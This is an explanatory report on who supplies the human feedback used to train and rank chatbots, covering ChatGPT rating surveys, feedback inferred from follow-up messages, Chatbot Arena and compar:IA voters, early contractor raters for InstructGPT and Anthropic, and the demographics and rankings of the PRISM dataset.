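To find out why people press the buttons, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after the product's launch. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums popular with programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on a chat server for ChatGPT users. They also paid people through Prolific, an online panel, after screening them with questions about chatbot use and feedback.

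This recruitment produced an unusual group. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had used tools for AI or data science beyond casual exploration. About 76% had given ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and just over half of those who had said they did so at least half the times they used it.

These answers are far from the 2% of conversations that Google's developers rated. Part of the gap must come from the recruitment, which favored people who give feedback. People may also misremember how often they rate, and someone who rates one reply in a long session could fairly say they rated "that time". The survey can't show what share of ChatGPT's users press the buttons, and Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample doesn't statistically represent ChatGPT's users or those who give feedback.

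The survey is more useful for comparing its respondents with one another. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written a comment. Both links were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first link also holds among users in general, frequent users have more influence on the ratings, because they are more likely to rate at all and see more answers they could rate.

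Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked the 152 people who had written comments why they did it. The main reason was to contribute to the development of AI, followed by giving feedback on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting new features. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. The researchers attribute this to the design of the buttons, which collect one person's view of one answer and don't let users discuss a problem together. The design may well matter, but a sample with so many AI enthusiasts would probably care about performance anyway.

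Another 78 people explained why they had given no feedback:

- 27 didn't know that they could.
- 21 lacked the time or interest.
- 17 were satisfied and saw no need.
- 7 weren't sure how to do it.
- 5 had other reasons.
- 1 was dissatisfied but didn't expect feedback to help.

People don't give feedback for several reasons, many of them unrelated to the quality of the answer. This is a problem for a reward model that counts the lack of a heart against a reply. But the numbers are small and come from people who were willing to fill in a survey about feedback, so the proportions may be quite different among ordinary users.

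For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 volunteers for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot's response disappoints them. Eleven were experienced users from large technology companies and academic institutions. The other five, who included school teachers, retired people and domestic workers, had little experience with chatbots for complex tasks. The interviews dealt mainly with corrections that people type into the conversation, and only incidentally with rating buttons.

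The experienced users often repeated their request, started a new conversation, switched to another chatbot or finished the work themselves. Some knew that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why. The inexperienced users often gave up, and several hadn't realized they could give feedback, including one who said ChatGPT "never asked me to".

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but not knowing about feedback comes up in both the interviews and the survey. If inexperienced users tend to leave without giving feedback, a developer will hear mostly from people who already know how to get what they want from a chatbot.

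In a second study, the same team tested whether a different interface would get better feedback. They recruited through mailing lists and internal channels at technology companies and universities, and 20 people completed the study. Each did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, an experimental version in which users could highlight a passage, comment on it, or have the chatbot ask them what they wanted changed.

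With FeedbackGPT, the average feedback message grew from 242 to 585 characters, and the share that gave specific instructions rose from 66% to 91%. The messages did not become significantly clearer, and nine participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them. The results suggest that poor feedback is partly due to the interface. But participants had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task, so the study can't show whether people would make this effort in everyday use, or whether anyone who normally gives no feedback would start.

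### Raters' age, country and language

A search of the research literature found no developer's figures on the age, country or language of the people who press rating buttons, though a company may have published some elsewhere. Several companies could probably produce them. OpenAI, for example, could take the methods it used to produce figures on ChatGPT's users and apply them to the messages that receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

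The closest substitute is the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, in which people in different demographic groups gave each type of feedback at broadly similar rates, though how likely they were to write a comment depended somewhat on where they lived. This is weak evidence that the groups rate equally often in general, because a survey that seeks out people who give feedback will find plenty of them in every age group, even if young users are far more likely to rate than older ones. The Prolific participants also had to be fluent in English, so the survey is a poor guide to differences between languages.

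Meta and Anthropic have mostly published data about the topics of rated conversations. These data do not confirm that the people who give hearts in Meta's data are younger or lonelier than other users, since people of any age may thank a chatbot for a kind reply.

### Reading feedback from the next message

Developers can also infer feedback from what users type next. A user who writes "thanks, that fixed it" is approving of the last answer, and one who writes "no, I meant the other file" is criticizing it. A language model can sort millions of such messages, so this method includes many people who never press a button.

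Nam and colleagues used a language model to analyze the conversations of 372 Google developers. The model labeled each message that followed a reply as positive, neutral or negative. It labeled about 8% of all messages positive or negative, more than 13 times the share of replies that the developers had rated with a button.

About 7% of all messages expressed negative feeling and only 1% positive, whereas about four in five ratings on Claude were thumbs-up. The products and users differ, but so do the reasons for responding. Developers usually have to complain about faulty code to get a better version, but can carry on without comment if the code works. Switching from buttons to inferred feedback could therefore make a company's approval appear to fall sharply, even if its chatbot hadn't changed.

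The labels also contain errors. The program often mislabeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step that separated the developer's own words from the pasted text. Two of them then labeled a sample by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. The match rate was higher for negative messages (85%) than for positive ones (69%).

Mistakes about neutral messages may matter most, because the program labeled about 75% of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those expressed approval or annoyance, the program missed more than twice as many reactions as it found. Only 32 messages had both a button rating and a positive or negative label from the program. The two measures were clearly related in these messages, but that doesn't show how well they would agree for people who never rate.

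Follow-up questions are also hard to interpret, because some users ask them to hear more about a subject and others because the chatbot keeps failing. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on feedback inferred from real conversations, treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement and therefore as mild approval. That is reasonable in the first case, but at Google, conversations with negative feeling lasted about ten turns on average, compared with about six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

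*WildReward* fills other gaps using the surrounding messages. When a user approves of the answers before and after an ambiguous exchange on the same topic, the method counts the middle answer as a success too. This step increased the number of positive examples by about 12,300, or 29%. The full dataset has about 186,000 examples, but some of the positive ones are guesses, because the user expressed no view on that answer.

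Users' annoyance can also be a poor guide to quality. *WildReward* notes that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, so their negative messages are misleading there. Meta had the same problem with its heart button, so switching from buttons to messages doesn't remove it.

Inferred feedback can be more informative than a thumbs-down. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers sort customers' replies into five types. One type is a plain rejection, and another is a correction that the assistant could have anticipated from the customer's profile or from common sense. Such a correction gives the developers something specific to fix.

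It is less clear that this extra detail produces a better chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the WildChat and LMSYS conversation logs to test whether a model improved more when trained on the content of users' complaints, such as a request for clarification, as well as on whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. The feedback also came from visitors to two free research sites, who are not typical chatbot users.

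People also differ in how they express annoyance. After the same bad answer, one user may write "this is useless" and another "could you try once more, please?" A program that looks for negative feeling will record the first and may well miss the second. Inferred feedback therefore gives less weight to polite and reserved people, just as buttons give less weight to people who don't press them. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that personality and stress affect what users express. Norms of politeness probably also differ between languages and countries, but a study of developers at one company is not suited to measuring this.

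Some people leave no feedback in either channel. In the Google sample, about a third of conversations had only one user message, so the reply got no follow-up. The last reply in a longer conversation has no follow-up either, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. The inexperienced users in *Feedback by Design* often gave up, so a program that reads the next message would miss much of their dissatisfaction.

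## Who votes on public comparison sites

Visitors to comparison arenas rate answers far more often than ordinary chatbot users do. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that the site's visitors had held more than 700 million conversations and cast 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, while Google's developers used their coding assistant's rating buttons in about one conversation in fifty. This is probably partly because Arena's visitors have to vote to learn which models wrote the two answers.

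Many visitors don't vote. Chiang and colleagues estimated that more than a million people had visited the site by March 2024, but it had only about 90,000 voters that January. Some visitors come to chat with a single model, which doesn't require a vote. LMArena, as the company was then called, told visitors in a 2025 post not to feel pressure to vote when unsure which answer was better. The site has a button for ties, but visitors with a clear preference may be more likely to vote.

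### What is known about Arena's visitors

Arena had more than 10 million visitors a month in June 2026. By October the company was claiming tens of millions, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). That is a large audience for a site that began as a student project, though far smaller than ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

Most of the votes are recent. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) gives a total of just over 3 million votes by April 2025, and that total grew roughly 27-fold in the next 14 months. The public log that Chen and colleagues analyzed ends in August 2024 and contains about 1.8 million votes, or 2% of the June 2026 total. Arena now also has leaderboards for images, video and web development, which may attract people who never voted on text. The log is therefore better evidence about the site's early voters than about its current ones.

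Arena describes its users as "builders, researchers, and creative professionals". The 2025 post adds that voters are unpaid and include experts whom a company could not hire through a labeling firm. Arena gives no numbers to support either description. It sells evaluations based on its voters' feedback, so it has a commercial reason to present them as skilled. Chiang and colleagues, who ran the site as a research project, also expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, but they had not surveyed anyone.

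The public log doesn't record voters' age, sex or occupation, so an estimate such as "80% male" is only a guess unless it comes from a survey of voters or figures from the company. The voters may well be mostly men, as ChatGPT's early users were. But ChatGPT's gender balance changed within about two years, so even a good estimate for Arena's voters in 2023 might be wrong now.

Arena could probably find out more about its voters. Its homepage now offers visitors a free account, which can help Arena recognize the same person on several devices. The company could ask a random sample of account holders about themselves and publish the totals.

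Chiang and colleagues recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day in early 2024, with spikes when the site added new models or updated its leaderboard. Many voters evidently follow AI news closely enough to know when a new model has arrived.

### A few thousand busy addresses

Visitors to Arena can vote as often as they like. Angelopoulos compares voting on the site to democracy, but in an election each person has one vote.

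The 2023–24 log contains 491,867 voter codes, each derived from a network address. Chen and colleagues focused on votes between models that stayed the same throughout. There were 1,260,967 such votes, from 398,059 codes. The most active 1% of these codes, about 4,000, accounted for 22% of the votes. They averaged about 70 votes each, while the rest averaged 2.5.

Because the codes only roughly match people, these figures could exaggerate or understate the influence of a few voters. A code with 70 votes may belong to one enthusiast or to a computer science class. But internet providers reassign home IP addresses from time to time, so someone who votes 70 times over a year could look like a dozen occasional visitors. Nobody can tell from the log which error is larger.

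The same uncertainty affects estimates of how many voters return. Only 6% of the codes have votes at least a month apart. These codes account for 29% of the votes, about 15 each on average. The true share of people who returned is probably higher, since some would have had a new address by then.

The busiest voters also chose "both are bad" slightly more often. It made up 17.1% of all votes on unchanged models and 16.7% without the busiest 1% of codes, which implies that those codes chose it about 18.5% of the time. This difference doesn't show whether they also preferred different models, which would matter more for the leaderboard.

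Chiang and colleagues tested a way to identify voters who abuse the site. Their method compares a voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flags the voter if the differences are too large to be due to chance. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of 25 users who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. But the method assumes that honest voters will vote much as earlier voters did, so it could also flag people with sincere but unusual tastes, especially if they vote often.

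The researchers also checked whether voters had judged carefully. Graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed 160 randomly chosen comparisons and looked up the facts in each answer. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters overlooking factual errors. This is good evidence that most votes are serious, but it doesn't show that the wider public would vote the same way, because Berkeley graduate students are not typical chatbot users either.

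### Which languages the voters use

The language of the prompts is the only trait in the log that gives some idea of where voters come from. These are the languages of the votes on unchanged models:

| Language of the prompt | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 716,620 | 56.8% |
| Chinese | 132,682 | 10.5% |
| Russian | 113,583 | 9.0% |
| German | 35,544 | 2.8% |
| Korean | 31,229 | 2.5% |
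| Japanese | 25,218 | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 21,987 | 1.7% |
| Not identified | 69,549 | 5.5% |
| All others | 114,555 | 9.1% |

These shares don't follow the number of people who speak each language. Spanish has roughly 500 million speakers, about twice as many as Russian, but Russian prompts drew five times as many votes as Spanish ones. Korean, with about 80 million speakers, also drew more votes than Spanish. Every language missing from the table, including Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese, French and Polish, had fewer than 20,000 votes, or less than 1.6% of the total.

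Chinese and Russian are the most common languages after English, as in WildChat but not on ChatGPT. Part of the reason is probably that both research sites offer free access to OpenAI's models in countries where the company doesn't operate.

A prompt's language is only a rough guide to the voter's country. Many people write to chatbots in English even though it isn't their first language, especially about programming. Some of the votes on English prompts must therefore come from people in India, Brazil or Germany.

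The mix of languages changed quickly as the site grew. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with Russian and every other language each below 2%. The votes in the table date mostly from later in 2024. Even if all the unidentified prompts were in English, English's share would be only 62%. The two studies selected votes differently and may have identified languages differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain why Russian's share is more than four times as large in the later votes. A leaderboard that includes all these votes therefore combines the judgments of two rather different groups of voters.

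### Voters who became harder to please

The same voters can change their standards over time. This is hard to detect on an ordinary product, because developers often update a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues therefore used only dated versions that developers had promised not to alter, and open models whose published files don't change. If people judge the same two models more harshly than before, the cause must be the voters, their prompts, or the way the site runs the models and displays their answers.

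The monthly rise of 1.71 percentage points in "both are bad" votes is an estimate from a statistical model, but the rise also appears in the raw votes. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harder prompts don't seem to be the main reason. The rise was 1.63 points a month after adjustment for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points for easy English prompts in single-question conversations. Changes in how a company runs a model might also affect its answers, so the researchers looked separately at models whose answers had stayed about the same length and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. The rise persisted in every comparison, though these smaller figures leave some room for other causes.

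A new crowd of stricter voters could have produced the same trend. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes. Among the 24,508 codes with votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among the 1,292 codes with votes on the same pair of models over a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though with a wide margin of error. Different people may have voted from the same address, but most of these results probably reflect individuals whose judgments became harsher.

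Newcomers were also stricter. For each month later that a code first appeared, its first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Some of these newcomers were probably earlier voters with new addresses, so the comparison doesn't fully separate new people from returning ones.

Chen and colleagues think that people judge an answer against all the chatbots they have used, and expect more as chatbots improve. Site-wide figures fit this explanation. The average model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over that period.

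The change seems gradual, since voters who had just seen a strong model didn't judge the next pair more harshly. People's use of other chatbots may explain it, but the log doesn't record that use, so this can't be confirmed. Voters may also have learned to read answers more carefully and notice mistakes they would once have missed.

In the last week of the log, in August 2024, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs jumped by 8.7 points, a rise that had previously taken about five months. People's expectations don't usually change that quickly, so a different crowd, different prompts or a technical change was probably involved. Without that week, the share rose by an average of 1.56 points a month.

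Ordinary users may not have become stricter at the same pace. People who visit a site to compare the latest models see more of the progress than people who use one chatbot once a week. The pace varied even among Arena's voters, from 1.5 points a month for English and Japanese prompts to 3.75 for Korean ones.

### Combining votes from different years

By August 2024, voters were 17.8 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models than in May 2023. Because voters' standards rose, their judgments of whether an answer is good enough can't be compared across years without correcting for that change.

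The same problem can affect training. If a developer combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024, an answer from 2023 could have a better label than an equally good one from 2024. A reward model trained on both sets could then learn to give higher scores to answers with habits that happened to be common in 2023, such as a particular opening phrase.

Rising standards also make the eight-point rise in Claude's share of thumbs-up harder to interpret. If Claude's users were becoming stricter too, the rise may understate how much the model improved.

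Developers can correct for a general change in standards by keeping some old models in the test. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 unchanged models. "Both are bad" votes had risen significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, the researchers estimated the month-by-month change from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. After this correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Anyone tracking satisfaction with a product could use the same method, provided the same kinds of people judge the old and new models.

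Votes for the better of two answers are safer to combine, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. But in 2023 that share fell at one point to 9.4 points below its May level. Those months had few votes and few models, so the drop may be weak evidence about voters in general. Still, the evidence for stability comes mainly from 2024.

Rising standards can still affect a ranking's scores, depending on how the formula treats "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues' ratings count each one as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, it scores about 62% and leads by 83 points. If rising standards reduce the decisive share to 55%, it scores 59% and leads by 64 points. The gap shrinks by almost a quarter even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. The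 order of the models stays the same in this example, but a reader might think the weaker model was catching up.

Votes can become less relevant even if they are still accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), best known for criticizing developers' private tests on Chatbot Arena, also argues that old comparisons stop reflecting current performance as prompts change and models retire. The site's changing mix of languages is another reason to treat old votes with care.

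### The French state's arena

A government can try to attract a different crowd. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a free comparison site run by France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. The site opened in October 2024 to collect preferences in French and teach the public about chatbots. The interface avoids technical terms, and visitors don't need an account. After voting, they see the models' names and an estimate of how much energy the answers used.

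By February 7, 2026, compar:IA had more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. About 89% of the data was in French and 9% in English. If the votes have the same mix of languages as the prompts, more than 220,000 of them concern French conversations. Chatbot Arena's 2023–24 log has fewer than 20,000 votes on French conversations with unchanged models, so a site designed for one language can greatly increase the number of votes in it. Many French speakers live in Belgium, Canada and Africa, so the language doesn't show where the voters live.

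Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily. Natural science and technology was the most common subject of prompts, at 18%, followed by education at 14%. Termignon and colleagues think classroom use may be one reason. The project also offers materials for workshops where groups discuss the models' answers, and more than 1,400 potential workshop leaders have registered to receive them.

Students could soon make up most of the voters. Pix, a French platform for learning and certifying digital skills, has added compar:IA to its course on AI, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. If one in six of them voted once, their votes would match the total from the site's first 16 months.

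Teachers can bring in students who would never have looked for such a site, which reduces one kind of self-selection. But classroom votes come mainly from young people, who may be testing the models with homework questions or whatever the teacher suggests. Termignon and colleagues argue that votes reflect spontaneous public interest because voters receive no pay, rankings or badges. That may be true of people who find the site themselves, but is less convincing for students completing a lesson.

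The researchers say that participation in the site is voluntary and that users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. They think promoting the site through schools and public institutions strengthens this tendency, and they warn that the results may not apply to people with weaker digital skills or different habits. The site's emphasis on French may also encourage visitors to ask about French culture more often than they would in everyday use.

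The compar:IA project publishes conversations openly, after removing the roughly 5% in which a program detects personal data. Visitors know this and are often reluctant to enter confidential work, so the researchers believe that law, healthcare and company business are underrepresented. A model popular on the site may therefore not be the one a French lawyer would prefer for drafting a contract.

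Like Chatbot Arena's public log, compar:IA's data don't include voters' age, education or occupation. The site's designers don't ask for these details because they want to protect privacy and make voting easy, so they can't tell whether students and older adults prefer different models, or adjust the results if one group casts a disproportionate share of the votes. They are considering optional questions, including one about familiarity with AI. These would help, but the people who choose to answer might differ from those who don't.

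## Who is recruited and paid to rate, and what the PRISM dataset added

Researchers who recruit and pay raters can choose whom to invite and ask for details that comparison arenas don't collect, such as age, education and country. The first developers to train chatbots on human ratings made little use of these options. They hired a few dozen contractors, chose them mainly for the quality of their work, and then sent them a voluntary survey.

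### The contractors behind the first chatbots

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors found through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening test that candidates took first. In one part, they ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI generally wanted at least 75% agreement with its own researchers. This screening is a reasonable way to find careful workers, but it also favors people who share the researchers' tastes.

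Anthropic instead invited experienced US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the busiest workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was most sophisticated and varied. They didn't screen workers for agreement with the researchers, and a later check found that the two groups preferred the same answer only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

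How Anthropic paid people also affected whose judgments counted most. Its regular group had around 30 members, about half from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, which pays by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers also signed up for more work. They supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, so each had, on average, four to six times as much influence as an Upwork worker.

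Both companies surveyed their raters. The figures for Anthropic come from a comparison in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and describe the people who contributed most of the company's data.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 19 | 28 |
| Men | 50% | 54% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 0% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 68% |
| Main nationalities or countries | Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%), American (17%) | US (100%) |

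Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in the InstructGPT column, and about half of OpenAI's contractors didn't answer. Still, the two groups clearly differed in nationality and ethnicity. Both were mostly graduates, with almost nobody over 55.

Other early projects were similar. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that searched the web for answers, five of the 56 contractors provided about half the data. The raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, were more likely to be white and American. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes an early Google chatbot model, reports that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the raters and that the raters might not reflect the product's users.

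Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the preferences of its contractors and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because they had written most of the prompts whose answers the contractors judged. OpenAI had admitted most of these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, unlike users who rate answers to their own questions.

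OpenAI tested whether different contractors would have preferred different answers. It hired a second group through the same two companies, without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. OpenAI also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and used it to predict the fifth group's choices. The model was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people whose ratings it had been trained on.

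The small drop suggests that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of a few people. But everyone in these tests did online contract work through the same companies, so the results are weak evidence about people outside that workforce. The choice between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also fairly easy, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. Raters from different backgrounds might agree on that choice even if they would disagree about which of two good answers was better.

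### What developers disclose now

Those surveys are more than four years old. *Decoding Alignment* (August 2025), a review of what developers publish about their training, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. The review doesn't cover models released since then, and other companies may have disclosed more.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, says that many preference judgments come from very small pools of raters, sometimes the developer's own staff. Some developers have also tried training on AI-generated judgments, which the overview says shifts decisions from the raters to the model that acts as judge and the people who write its instructions. In that case, even a complete list of raters' ages and countries would describe only part of the influence on a chatbot.

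### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and other institutions created PRISM to record both who the raters were and what they preferred. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that they recruited 1,500 people through the online panel Prolific between November 22 and December 22, 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They had to be fluent in English and born in the country where they lived, although 12% turned out not to meet the second condition.

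Prolific's members are concentrated in a few countries. About 70% of eligible members lived in the US or the UK. All 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa, and Asia had only 32. The researchers therefore ran 33 separate recruitment drives and limited the number of places for each country outside the US and the UK.

For the US and UK, the researchers used samples that Prolific matched to a simplified census on age, sex and ethnicity. They planned for 300 people in each country but got 386 in the US and 341 in the UK, partly because cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who came back after Prolific had given their places to others. Prolific also gives places to other groups if those reserved for one group, such as people over 65, fill slowly. After collecting the data, the researchers trimmed both samples to fit the census more closely, but some groups' shares still differed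 from it by up to seven percentage points.

In the opening survey, participants described their own values and wrote a set of rules they would like a chatbot to follow. They then rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qualities such as being factual, fluent and helpful received average ratings between 86 and 89. Participants agreed much less about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect the user's values, with ratings that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

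Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations, two of each type:

- **Unguided:** the participant could talk about anything.
- **Values guided:** the participant raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family.
- **Controversy guided:** the participant raised something that people in their community or country disagree about.

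After the participant's first message, up to four randomly chosen models replied. The participant rated each reply with a slider, and the software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at a time for the participant to rate. At the end, the participant explained what had been good or bad.

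This design largely prevents a few enthusiasts from dominating the results, as they can on an arena with no voting limit. Participants completed 5.7 conversations on average, and most completed close to that number. The slider also provides more information than a vote, because it distinguishes a choice between two excellent answers from a choice between two terrible ones. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85.

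### Who took part in PRISM

The participants were born in 75 countries, the figure often quoted, but lived in 38. The table groups the participant data that Kirk and colleagues published.

| | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| **Residence** | |
| United States | 25.7% |
| United Kingdom | 22.7% |
| Rest of Europe | 18.0% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 9.9% |
| Latin America (almost all Mexico and Chile) | 8.9% |
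| Africa (almost all South Africa) | 5.9% |
| Israel | 4.1% |
| Canada | 3.6% |
| Asia outside the Middle East (Japan and South Korea) | 1.2% |
| **Age** | |
| 18–34 | 50.1% |
| 35–54 | 29.7% |
| 55–64 | 13.1% |
| 65 or over | 7.1% |
| **Education** | |
| University degree | 58.6% |
| Some university, no degree | 15.7% |
| Vocational training | 8.3% |
| Secondary school or less | 16.8% |
| **English** | |
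| Native speaker | 59.1% |
| Fluent or advanced | 37.7% |
| Intermediate or basic | 3.3% |
| **Chatbot use before the study** | |
| Had used one directly | 77.5% |
| Had not | 17.3% |
| Unsure | 5.3% |

About 80% of participants lived in the US, Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. None lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, which together have nearly half of the world's people. Participants were born in 75 countries, many of them represented by only one to three people. The sample included 31 Muslims and five Hindus, too few to support conclusions about either group. About 99% of the text was in English.

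The participants were also unusually familiar with chatbots for 2023. More than three-quarters had already used one directly, while 18% of American adults in Pew's survey that year had used ChatGPT. The figures cover different countries and products, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation. Still, only 7% of participants used a chatbot or a product with one built in every day. In that respect, they were probably closer to ordinary users of the time than Chatbot Arena's early visitors were.

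PRISM was still a large improvement on earlier datasets. It included 106 people aged 65 or over, an age group missing from the surveys of InstructGPT's and Anthropic's raters. About 41% of participants had no university degree, compared with about one in ten of InstructGPT's respondents.

### How topics varied with background

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, but about 30% of the messages didn't fit any of them. Topics depended strongly on the type of conversation. People talked about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked to discuss something controversial, and about recipes and travel when free to choose.

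The topics people raised also varied with their background. After adjusting for the type of conversation, the researchers tested the links between each topic and traits such as sex, age, religion and region, and 11% of the links were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

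But most of the tested links weren't significant, and people from different backgrounds often asked very similar things. The researchers grouped messages with nearly the same meaning and found that 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random groups would be. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still differed in which answers they preferred. Raters can therefore affect a result through both the questions they ask and the answers they prefer.

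### How the ranking depended on the raters

All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier and are obsolete, so PRISM's ranking is of no use for choosing a chatbot today. It can still help show how much a ranking depends on who is asked.

Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type. They compared the models' scores for the same opening message and ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. They then repeated the ranking for different groups:

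- Among Americans, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall position of second.
- Among people from Asia, the smallest Llama 2, a model from Meta, fell seven places.
- Among people from Africa, Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven places.

They also made separate rankings for Europe, the UK, Latin America, and Australia and New Zealand, but didn't single out a shift in any of those.

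The American result is the most reliable of the three because it draws on the largest group. At most 60 participants were from Asia and 118 from Africa, and the researchers found that even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. With so few people, almost any of the top ten models could rank highly. A seven-place shift could therefore reflect a real regional preference or the tastes of a few dozen people. The larger shifts came from the smaller groups, as expected if chance played a part.

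The topic of conversation also affected how well models did. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer could therefore get a different top-rated model from the same raters by asking them to discuss a different topic.

In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from each national sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the others liked less.

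For example, suppose two models would average 70 and 65 points if everyone rated them, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a person's rating of one model is unrelated to their rating of the other. A group of 10 raters would give the worse model the higher average about a third of the time, and a group of 100 would do so about 8% of the time. With 21 models to choose from, there are many more chances to pick the wrong one. The 20 people who produced most of Anthropic's early data each gave far more ratings, which reduces the noise in each person's average but doesn't make the group larger.

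The researchers also let 100 people from a single demographic group choose for everyone. In the US sample, when only men chose, the result was worse for people who weren't men and for the sample as a whole. When only white people chose, the average for the whole sample was at least as good as when a mixed group chose, but people who weren't white were worse off. The average could still be that high because white participants made up most of the US sample, a larger share than in the census.

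No model in the US sample was rated highest in most of its conversations. The most popular one received the highest rating in 45% of the conversations where it appeared. It was usually compared with three others, so it did clearly better than the 25% expected if all four were equally good.

### Why GPT-4 came ninth

PRISM's overall ranking surprised Kirk and colleagues. Command, from the Canadian company Cohere, came first. Zephyr came fourth, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in fifth, and the smallest Llama 2 came seventh, ahead of GPT-4 in ninth. Both Zephyr and this Llama 2 have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small even for 2023. When the researchers applied the same method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's models did significantly better than in PRISM and Zephyr did significantly worse.

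The researchers suggested that the topics, the participants or the incentives could explain the difference. Arena's visitors often asked for help with code and other tasks, where a more capable model has a clear advantage, while PRISM's participants mostly discussed values and controversies. The researchers also read comparisons between Command and the two GPT-4 models, then tested their guesses on all the answers in the dataset. Refusals lowered scores the most. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them less. Longer answers, numbered points and a closing question raised scores.

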